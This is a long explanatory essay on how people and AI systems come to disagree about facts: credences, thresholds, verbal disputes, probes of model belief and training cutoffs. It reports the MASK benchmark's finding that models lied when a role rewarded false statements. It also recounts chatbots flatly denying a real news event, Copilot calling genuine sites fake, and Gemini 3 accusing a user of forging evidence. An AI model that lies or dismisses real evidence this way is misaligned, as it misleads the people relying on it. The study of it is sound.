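# Disagreement of fact between people and AI systems: different facts, different representations, different probabilities

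## What are a person and a machine disagreeing about when they disagree about a fact?

A person and an AI system disagree about a fact when they give different answers to a question that has a true answer, such as whether a valve is open or whether a bridge is going to collapse. This differs from a conflict of aims. An engineer may want a bridge to stay standing and have a monitoring system designed to help with that, yet keep the bridge open when the system recommends closing it.

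Disagreements of fact between people and machines are common. Glisic, Adriaenssens and Zonta (2012), in *The impact of monitoring on decision making*, observe that bridge managers often decide from experience or common sense, more or less regardless of the instrument readings. Neither side is always right, so knowing which is better on average doesn't settle a particular case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorted the answers of people and AI systems on several question sets by who got each item right. On most sets, the items only the AI got right far outnumbered those only the person got right. On the Hidden Agenda set, though, the two disagreed on 60% of the items and their errors hardly overlapped.

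The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, while conflicting interests may call for negotiation. More sensor data won't help two parties who agree on the facts about a bridge but want different things done with it.

### Four places where two parties can differ

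A proposition is a claim that is true or false, such as "the valve is open". In the plainest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), two parties disagree about a proposition when one believes it and the other disbelieves it or suspends judgment. But confidence comes in degrees, and the entry also uses "disagreement", a little artificially by its own account, for any difference in confidence. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and a divergence is a gap between two parties' credences in the same proposition.

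A party's recommendation depends on more than its credences. We can model each party, human or machine, as starting with the set of possible situations it can describe. It rules some of these out using accepted facts, which are propositions it treats as settled and reasons from without weighing them again. It then spreads its credences over the remaining situations, assigns a loss to each outcome, and recommends the action with the lowest expected loss.

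The philosopher Isaac Levi described human inquirers in nearly these terms in *Degrees of Belief* (2005). In his account, a conceptual framework fixes which states of belief an inquirer can be in, full beliefs separate the serious possibilities from the rest, and the inquirer uses probabilities over the serious possibilities to calculate the expected value of each option. The picture requires only that something in a machine does each of these four jobs, whether or not the machine believes anything in the sense that a person does.

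Accepting something as a fact is different from having a credence very close to 1 in it, as an example in Weatherson's *Belief* (2024) shows. Sully, a Boston Red Sox fan, gets a free choice between two bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win baseball's World Series this year. The other pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins again this year. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees two possibilities, a Red Sox win and no Red Sox win. He takes the $60 bet because it does at least as well in both. His anxious friend Mack wonders whether it might have been 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely, and takes the same bet. They make the same choice, but Mack considers a possibility that Sully leaves out. Weatherson's test for what someone takes as given is to write out their decision as a table, with one column for each possibility they consider, and find the propositions that are true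 in every column.

The difference shows when the stakes change. According to Weatherson, most people go back to treating a remembered fact as merely probable when a lot depends on it. He also imagines a character called Stubbie, who never does this, and who goes hiking with a Melbourne street directory because it is the map he always uses. A monitoring program with the age of the bridge deck entered as a constant is much like Stubbie, because it uses the same figure however much money or however many lives depend on it.

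Two parties can also accept exactly the same facts and have different credences. Levi holds that each party also commits to a rule for turning its settled beliefs into probabilities, and that the logic of probability doesn't single out one such rule as correct. He also allows a credence to be a range rather than a single number, say from 1% to 5%, and then several actions can be defensible at once.

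### When to close a bridge

Suppose that closing a bridge costs 1 unit, a collapse costs 50, and closing the bridge in time avoids that loss. If the probability of collapse is p, leaving the bridge open has an expected cost of 50 × p, so closing it is cheaper on average when p is above 1/50, or 2%. Meteorologists have long used the general rule of protecting when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the rule to Thompson and Brier in 1955.

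Suppose an engineer assigns a probability of 1% and a monitoring system assigns 5%. The expected cost of keeping the bridge open is then 0.5 using the engineer's figure and 2.5 using the system's. The engineer keeps the bridge open, while the system recommends closing it. They use the same costs and accepted facts but different probabilities.

Suppose instead that the engineer and the system both put the probability of a collapse at 3% but differ in values. The engineer treats a collapse as 20 times as bad as a closure, while the system still uses 50. The engineer's threshold for closure is therefore 1/20, or 5%, and the system's is 1/50, or 2%, so only the system recommends closure. If an inspection raised both estimates to 10%, both would recommend closure, but they would still differ on how bad a collapse would be.

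A person and an AI system can also disagree because they accept different facts. Say both agree that the probability of collapse is 0.5% if a crew replaced the worn bearings last year and 5% if nobody did. The engineer watched the crew replace them, but the system relies on an older inspection record and assumes the original bearings are still in place. The engineer therefore puts the probability at 0.5% and the system puts it at 5%, even though they agree on both conditional probabilities. Correcting the record would end the dispute. If the system had treated the replacement as an open question, it would have recommended keeping the bridge open once its credence in the replacement passed two thirds, because the weighted average of 0.5% and 5% would then be below 2%. But this system treats it as settled that the old bearings are in place, so it has no intermediate credence in the replacement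 that could rise past that point.

The last possibility is that one party can't describe a situation that the other is worried about. Suppose the engineer and the system both put the chance of a collapse from cracks in the deck at 1%. The engineer adds 2% for scour, in which a river digs the ground out from under a pier, and wants the bridge closed because the total is 3%. The system's categories cover only the deck, so it can't assign scour any probability, even a low one. It stays at 1% and recommends leaving the bridge open. Steele and Stefánsson study this condition in reasoners generally in *Beyond Uncertainty*, and call it limited awareness.

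An apparent difference in values may also contain a disagreement about facts. The engineer who puts a collapse at 20 may care less about the same injuries and wreckage, or may think that hardly anyone crosses at night. In the second case, the number depends on a factual belief about traffic, and a traffic count could change it. Bolognani, Verzobio and colleagues (2018) separate the two in *Quantifying the benefit of SHM* (SHM is structural health monitoring, the use of sensors to track the state of a structure). They list four reasons why two rational people with the same sensor data may act differently, of which only the last is a matter of values: they began with different probabilities, they interpret the data through different models, they expect different outcomes from an action, or they weigh the same outcomes differently.

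They then work through a case in which two people differ only in how they weigh losses. A truck has hit a footbridge at Princeton University. The bridge is real, but its manager Malcolm and its owner Ophelia are invented. Both start at a 30% probability of serious damage and read the strain sensor in the same way. Both expect a month's closure to cost $139,800 and a failure to cost $881,600. But Malcolm is averse to risk and counts the larger loss as twice as bad as Ophelia does. On these figures, he closes the bridge once the probability of damage passes about 9%, and she waits until about 16%. For any strain reading between 170 and 310 microstrain (millionths of the sensor's length), he closes it and she doesn't, though they don't disagree about any fact.

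Bolognani and colleagues can set factual differences aside because they expect people of similar experience and education to agree about the facts. That assumption is reasonable for two structural engineers but poor for an engineer and a machine, which have no common schooling. Even among people, differing beliefs about what will happen cause much of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed the arguments in three debates about the risks of AI, mostly between experts, and found that the speakers disagreed mainly about predictions and about what causes what, and less about particular facts or which outcomes would be good.

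Two parties' recommendations are a poor guide to how much they disagree. The *Disagreement* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor, Laksha, who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgment on that question, but she still has to act, because the patient goes without surgery while she deliberates. The bridge, likewise, must be either open or closed. Parties at 1.9% and 2.1% can therefore give opposite advice if they fall on either side of the threshold for closing it, while parties at 3% and 60% both advise closure. Differences over probability and stakes can also offset each other. An engineer at 10% who rates the harm of a collapse at 20 and a system at 5% that rates it at 50 both favour closure, although they disagree about both the likelihood of a collapse and how bad it would be.

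A yes-or-no verdict leaves out even more, because it gives neither the probability nor the threshold behind it. Carter notes that weather services mostly issued yes-or-no forecasts, and he assumes that such a forecast names the more likely event, which sets a 50% threshold for everybody. A bridge-monitoring system built this way would report "no collapse" when the probability of collapse was 40%. An engineer who closed the bridge anyway might agree with the system about that probability.

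### Belief, attitude and words

The standard way to separate facts from values in a dispute comes from C. L. Stevenson, a mid-twentieth-century American philosopher of ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes his distinction between disagreement in belief, where the parties' beliefs cannot all be true, and disagreement in attitude, where their desires or preferences cannot all be satisfied. Two medical researchers who both want to cure a disease disagree in belief if they dispute whether a treatment works. Stevenson's own example of disagreement in attitude is a boy, John, who accepts everything his mother says about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway.

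A dispute can involve both kinds of disagreement at once. In a wage dispute, the union and the company want different things, and they may also have different beliefs about the cost of living. Stevenson thought moral disputes are nearly always mixed.

He counted incompatible beliefs as a disagreement only if at least one party wants or needs to reconcile them. Because one party is enough, we can apply this condition to a disagreement with a machine without deciding whether the machine minds being contradicted. The engineer has to do something about the bridge, so she needs to reconcile the 1% and 5% figures.

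Stevenson also saw that an action alone doesn't show which kind of difference lies behind it. A chess expert who plays a weak opening against a novice may believe the opening is strong, or may want to be kind. A recommendation to close a bridge is ambiguous in the same way, since it can come from a high estimate of the probability of collapse or from a judgment that a collapse would be very harmful.

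Some disputes are about neither belief nor attitude toward the matter in hand. William James told of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Everyone agrees about who moved where, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal, to a first approximation, when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. A verbal dispute therefore disappears when the parties stop using the expression.

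A dispute over whether a bridge is safe may be only about the word "safe". Suppose an engineer says that a bridge isn't safe, meaning that its strength falls below the margin in the design code, while a system labels it "safe" because its probability of collapse is under 2%. If both accept that the strength falls short of the margin and that the probability is 1%, they have nothing left to argue about without the word. Two other parties could disagree about a fact in the same words, if one put the probability of collapse at 1% and the other at 10%. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on what else the parties agree on, not on the sentence alone.

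He also warns that words sometimes matter. If a statute orders the closure of every "unsafe" bridge, somebody has to decide what the word covers, and that decision determines which bridges close. Changing the vocabulary also doesn't fix every mismatch in how two parties describe things. The system with no category for scour would still have none if the engineer called it erosion.

### Evidence and confidence

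A prior is a party's credence before it takes a given piece of evidence into account. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Together they determine the new credence. Suppose the prior for a bridge collapse is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and an alarm goes off that is ten times as probable on a failing bridge as on a sound one. The odds become 10 to 99, or about 9%, which is above the threshold for closing the bridge. An engineer who starts from the same prior but has heard that alarm go off on every cold morning might put the ratio at 1.5 and arrive at about 1.5%, which is below the threshold.

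Neither number shows whether a party's confidence deserves trust. There are two separate standards for judging that, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a party's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a party is well calibrated, about 70 in 100 of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Mirsky and colleagues make a similar distinction between the confidence a system expresses and its ability to tell its correct judgments from its incorrect ones.

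A person or a machine can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a system answers seven of ten questions correctly. If it assigns 70% to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, because its right and wrong answers get the same probability. If it assigns 90% to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one, it discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since none of the answers it rated at 80% is true.

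The threshold rule depends on calibration. Carter states that it gives the lowest long-run expense only if events occur as often as forecast. If a system gives each bridge a 5% chance of collapse when only 1 in 100 collapses, an owner following the rule would close every bridge, paying 1 each time to avoid an expected loss of 0.5.

### What a language model has to go on

Many of the machines that people now argue with are language models, the systems behind chat assistants. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation to build up an answer. These are probabilities of words, so treating them as credences about something like a bridge requires further argument.

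The computation draws on two sources of information. One is the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusted, first so that the model predicted its training text well and then so that its answers suited the people using it. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The other source is the text of the current conversation. That includes the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, and also whatever the surrounding software inserts, such as a company's instructions, the results of a web search or a reading from a sensor. (Many models take images as well.)

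Anything the model gets right or wrong about the world must come from its weights or from the text of the conversation. If a crew replaced the bearings after training ended, the weights don't reflect the change. An engineer who types the news into the conversation changes the text but not the weights, so a new conversation will begin without the correction unless software carries it over.

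## In what sense does a machine hold something to be true?

An engineer who watched a crew replace a bridge's bearings believes that the bearings are new, but the bridge's monitoring system calculates as if they were the original ones. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can believe anything, but with simple machines an engineer can find the source of a disagreement without settling that question. She has to find where the machine stores the proposition and how the machine uses it.

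### Records, readings, labels and answers

In a database, the proposition may be a single entry, the word "original" in the field for the bearings. The entry has no effect unless a program reads it, and many databases contain fields that no program reads. The entry becomes an accepted fact when a program uses it to calculate the risk of collapse and has no step that could revise it. Anyone with access can check this by reading the field and the code.

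Two programs can use the same sensor and still disagree about a bridge. A strain gauge on the bridge may output 240 microstrain because the steel has stretched, because the day is hot, or because the glue under the gauge is failing. One program may accept as fact that the strain is exactly 240 microstrain, while another may treat the reading as evidence and raise its probability of damage from 30% to 45%.

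A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Given a photograph of the bridge deck, it may compute a score of 0.62 for "cracked" and 0.38 for "sound", and print only the label "cracked", which doesn't show how close the scores were. The 0.62 works as a credence if the rest of the system acts on it, for example by sending an inspector whenever the score passes 0.5.

A language model has no database field where an engineer could look up whether the bearings are original, and its answer can change even when the evidence does not. The software usually picks words partly at random, so the same question may get "original" once and "new" the next time. Rephrasing the question may also change the answer, as may a company's instruction to reassure customers. One answer is therefore weak evidence that the model takes anything about the bearings as settled. Theories of machine belief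 are attempts to specify what better evidence would be.

### Does a language model believe anything?

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, it makes no difference how the system works inside.

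In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a pattern in a language model's computation that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. They look there because researchers can measure a person's credences by offering bets, but this doesn't work with a model, which can't collect winnings. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number in a model's computation, which nobody can do with a brain.

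Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting a pattern inside a model as a belief, each of which can be met by degrees. Accuracy requires the pattern to mark mostly truths as true on subjects where the model should be expected to answer correctly, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Coherence requires the marks to fit together, so that if "Paris is in France" is marked true, "Paris is not in France" is marked false, and a rephrased sentence gets the same mark as the original. Uniformity requires the same pattern to mark truth and falsehood for cities, numbers and every other subject. Use requires the pattern to affect what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets all four. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

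Others deny that a language model holds anything to be true. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe its output as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on how likely the next word is. In their view, nothing in this process separates a true continuation from a false one. They list seven things that people do when making judgments and a language model does not: start from perception, parse situations, draw on experience, have motives, reason about causes, monitor their own uncertainty and care about the consequences of error. They regard a model's "I'm not sure" as more text, with no inner signal of doubt behind it. They hold that their argument stands even when every answer is accurate.

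Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences of words. They object that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Likewise, a model that has to continue the phrase "New Orleans is in" may do better if it represents where New Orleans is. Their reply shows only that a model trained to predict words could also track the truth, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does.

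Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a different objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that outputs "the valve is open" has asserted nothing, and strictly speaking nobody can disagree with it. The practical problem would remain, because the output could still be a reason to check the valve, just as a smoke alarm's beep is a reason to check for a fire even though it has no literal meaning.

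### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist test into an experiment. If a model has a degree of belief about some fact, a single number should account for its answers to many different questions about that fact.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, with details such as age, weight and diabetes, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact was whether a particular player was one. The third domain was social science experiments, and the unknown fact was which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

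For every case, each model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the fact was, first as a probability, then as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and then as a choice among five probability ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) in three ways each. At the 10% threshold, for example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another offered a bet that won 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. A third said that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Anyone who only maximizes the expected result should give the same answer to all three.

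The hidden number, z, lies between 0 and 1, and Smolin and Wilder linked it to each yes-or-no decision with this formula:

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. Each decision prompt has its own α and β. Because β must be positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when z equals t, the value whose logit is −α/β. The odds of a "yes" are the ratio of the odds of z to the odds of t, raised to the power β.

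Suppose t is 10% and β is 2. When z is 20%, its odds (1 to 4) are 2.25 times the odds of t (1 to 9). Squaring 2.25 gives odds of about 5 to 1, so the model answers yes about 84% of the time. When z is 5%, it answers yes about 18% of the time. With a β of 10, those figures become almost 100% and almost 0%, so t is a nearly sharp cutoff between yes and no.

The formula's simplicity matters because a sufficiently flexible formula could reduce any behaviour to a single number, so any behaviour would pass the test. Smolin and Wilder also assumed that the probabilities a model states scatter around z, which puts z on the same scale as an ordinary probability.

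They estimated the formula's constants for each model and domain on one set of cases. On new cases, they calculated z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, then calculated it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance, how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions were much worse for less capable models, whose decisions tended to follow z only loosely, while the strongest models behaved almost like a switch. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

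The strongest models also passed a harder test, in which Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions in a domain and a prompt style they had not used to fit the formula. A number that a model stated in reply to one prompt predicted what the same model did in reply to others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's expressions of uncertainty are only wording.

In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. An engineer can therefore learn most of such a model's credence by asking for a probability. This works less well with weaker models, which often didn't apply the threshold in their instructions and whose actual threshold shifted with the wording. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. A weak model may state 12%, for example, and refuse a bet worth taking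 at anything above 10%. Smolin and Wilder interpret this as a real degree of belief that the model translates badly into numbers and choices, although they allow that refusing a bet could also reflect risk aversion.

They also asked whether a credence belongs to the model or to one conversation with it. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about a case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two engineers who consult the same model about the same bridge may therefore get answers based on different credences.

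These results don't show whether z is accurate, since a model that overestimated every patient's risk tenfold could still fit the formula well. The experiment also covers only single decisions about yes-or-no facts. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to call z a belief.

### Stated reasons and statements under pressure

Models are worse at reporting the reasons for a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. A formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. But the attribute the models said had mattered most was the one with the most influence in the formula only 61% of the time.

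Some of these mismatches involved near-ties between two attributes. Where the leading attribute was clearest, the mismatch rate fell to 11%. To test which account was better, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the prompt in 314 mismatches. Removing the attribute the formula picked out changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model named.

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have only "superficial" beliefs. They take the term from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that believing something consists of showing stable outward patterns of behaviour. The models in this experiment were fairly small, and the weight a model gives to safety may reflect a preference as well as a view about what helps patients. Even so, an engineer should be wary when a system recommends closing a bridge and gives the bearings as the reason. Something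 else may have driven the recommendation, so correcting the record about the bearings may not change it.

A model may also state something that contradicts its own answers elsewhere. To separate such statements from honest mistakes, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test what a model believes. They ask the model about a proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, they also ask two indirect questions. They count the model as having a belief only if all the answers agree, and otherwise record "no belief". Larger models pass this check more often.

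Ren and colleagues then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client, and count the statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. The ten models in their main table, all from early 2025 or before, lied in 27% to 63% of the examples. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement was true, its answers agreed with their verdicts 84% of the time. So an engineer who disagrees with what a company's chatbot says about a bridge may not disagree with the underlying model. She can check by asking the model the same question without the company's instructions.

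### Reading the activity inside

A probe is a small, separate program that estimates from a language model's internal activity whether the model represents a sentence as true. Each stage of the model's computation, called a layer, produces a long list of numbers for every word in the sentence. Researchers run many sentences already known to be true or false through the model, record the list at one layer (often for the last word), and train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones. The probe receives only these numbers, not the sentence itself. If each list had just two numbers, and true sentences tended to produce a high first number and a low second one, the probe could subtract the second from the first and convert the result to a value between 0 and 1. Real probes do something similar with thousands of numbers.

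A probe and an answer can differ because the probe has learned to detect something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that was over 80% accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. A probe might also be detecting what most Westerners believe or what anyone can easily check online. These possibilities are harder to rule out, because the true sentences on any list of well-established facts have both properties.

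Even a probe that detects truth may pick up information that the model doesn't use in its answer, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their conditions. Researchers can test for use by altering the numbers the probe reads and checking whether the model's output changes. The answer also depends on things other than a truth estimate, including the role the model is playing and the random choice of words. A model writing publicity might represent a sentence as false and write it anyway, and many researchers build probes in the hope of catching such cases.

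### How firmly a belief sits among others

Two beliefs can look equally strong but differ in how easily they can be dislodged. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" about equally but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. That competing possibility makes the belief about Oslo more fragile.

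Researchers trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, using statements about invented places and drugs for the last category. They count a statement as a belief if "true" gets the highest probability. To measure the stability of a belief P, they apply a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is another statement the model doesn't reject, and check whether the probability of "true" stays above a threshold. The stability is the share of these other statements that leave the probability above the threshold, so 88 out of 100 gives a stability of 0.88.

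That was in fact the typical average across 12 models for statements about where cities are. For statements about what drugs treat, it was 0.71. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of similar probability and challenged the models' answers. Confidence in the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the evidence was clear in only 11. They caution that a probe's output is an estimate of the model's support for a statement, not a direct observation of its credence. The stability scores also depend on how stability is measured.

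In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured something similar without looking inside the model. They took 995 questions that one model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading material to the conversation. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. One question asked for the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always answered Marcelo Viana until other speakers agreed on Jacob Palis.

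Xu and colleagues suspected that models had memorized some correct answers in isolation and held others together with related knowledge. For each target fact, they asked about roughly eight neighbouring facts, such as other details of Viana's career. Their score multiplies how often the model gets the target right by the geometric mean of how often it gets each neighbour right. Among questions that models had always answered correctly, accuracy later fell less for the top 35% by this score than for the bottom 35%. For example, when simulated peers argued for a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy dropped by 11% in the top group and 23% in the bottom one.

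An engineer can use the same method on a system that keeps answering that the bearings are original, by asking when the last inspection was, what condition the bearings were in and when they are due for replacement. But she shouldn't score the answers as Xu and colleagues do, because their measure gives credit only for correct ones. A system with detailed and consistent but outdated information about the bridge would score low, even though its mistaken belief might be firmly held. To detect such a belief, she has to check whether the answers agree with one another, true or not, as Ren and colleagues do.

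## Why do people and machines take different things as settled fact?

A language model can become outdated on every subject at once, because its weights stay fixed while the world changes. By contrast, one outdated database entry can make a bridge's monitoring system wrong about just the bearings. A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. If the cutoff was a year ago, the model and someone who reads the news may take different things as settled about who governs a country or what a safety rule requires.

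### Where the training data end

A model's coverage of events can become patchy well before its training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. They then looked for dates when a model's scores fell abruptly. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, when its scores collapsed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude's main training data may have ended in early 2023, with a limited amount of later text added. Such a model may have facts about one event in 2024 but none about another from the same week.

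Even when a model has a strict training cutoff, its knowledge of events declines gradually around that date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how improbable several models trained only on historical text rated descriptions of events between 1700 and 2025. The improbability began to rise around the cutoff rather than exactly at it, probably because people keep writing about an event for years. A model with a 1913 cutoff was trained on nothing that people wrote in the 1920s about 1912.

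Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok-4 gave November 2023, about a year too early. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its scores fell in September 2023 and the company's own figure was July 2024. Some models are also trained to decline questions about anything after an official date. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4o denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onward, in line with its official cutoff, but a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date. A model may therefore be trained to say "I don't know about that" even when it could answer the question. Other models decline too rarely. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions about events after the September 2023 drop in its scores.

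An outdated fact is hardest to notice when the question doesn't seem to be about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. It applied older, less protective US thresholds. The European Union's limit has been 15 micrograms since February 2024, but the model's training data probably ended in October 2023, and its answer gave no sign that its figures might be out of date.

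### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Most chat assistants can now search the web, but a search tool helps only when the assistant uses it. On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett of *Wired* magazine asked four chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a search assistant, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise. Claude first answered that it had no record of such an event, then searched the web and found the news. Google's Gemini also answered correctly.

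*Wired* said the wrong answers were expected because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disputes this in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they conclude that ChatGPT had failed to search the first time.

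Searches take time and computing power, so assistants use automatic rules to decide which questions need one. The companies don't disclose these rules. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so may have devoted less computation to it. The Tow Center's explanation fits the facts better than *Wired*'s, since the event was only a few hours old and an assistant could have learned of it only by searching, however recent its training cutoff.

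The lack of a search still doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the event. Claude's weights contained nothing about the raid either, and Claude said so in its first reply. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, attributes the denials to the models' lack of a stable picture of the world that they can revise. But that would apply to Claude as much as to ChatGPT. The difference is that ChatGPT treated the missing record as evidence that the raid hadn't happened.

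### No record, or no event?

When a statement is missing from a system's records, the system can treat it as false, which programmers call the closed-world assumption, or as unknown, which they call the open-world assumption. The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, because if the timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., there isn't one. A doctor who finds no mention of allergies in a new patient's file should make the open-world assumption and ask about them.

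Whether to treat a statement missing from the records as false depends on how likely the records would be to contain it if it were true. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a crew did or didn't replace a bridge's bearings last year, then finds no entry in the maintenance log. If crews log 95% of replacements, the probability of a missing entry is 5% if they did the work and 100% if they didn't. The odds of a replacement are then 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%, so she can nearly treat "not in the log" as "not done". But if the log ends before last year, the entry would be missing either way, and her credence should stay at 50%.

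A language model's weights contain no record of events after its training cutoff. If the cutoff was before January 2026, the weights would contain no report of US forces capturing Maduro that month whether or not it happened, so the missing report is no evidence that it didn't. The model could still assign the raid a low probability because countries seldom seize foreign presidents, which would justify some doubt but not a flat denial.

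Perplexity's reply treated a lack of information about an invasion as evidence that none had happened. It called Maduro the president "as of late 2025", but still stated that there had been no invasion, and suggested that the user might have read misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. A model can make this inference in its text without a programmed closed-world rule, because confident denials are a common reply to strange claims.

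The closed-world pattern can persist even after a search. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked ChatGPT about the capture in a separate test two days after the raid. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about it but treated them as speculative. In May, Coleman (2026), a user of Microsoft's Copilot, complained on the company's forum that Copilot still called the capture fake news. When Coleman gave it links to *The New York Times* and the US defence department, Copilot replied that the sites weren't real. This is one user's account, but the failure it describes differs from a missing search because Copilot contradicted evidence that was already in the conversation.

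### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

When a conversation contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer has to follow one or the other. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. The model replied that he was trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its training data ran only through 2024.

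Karpathy's own account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model. He showed Gemini news articles, images and Google search results. Its replies called them all fake, accused him of making them with generative AI and listed "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries. Then he realized he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched the web, accepted the date and apologized.

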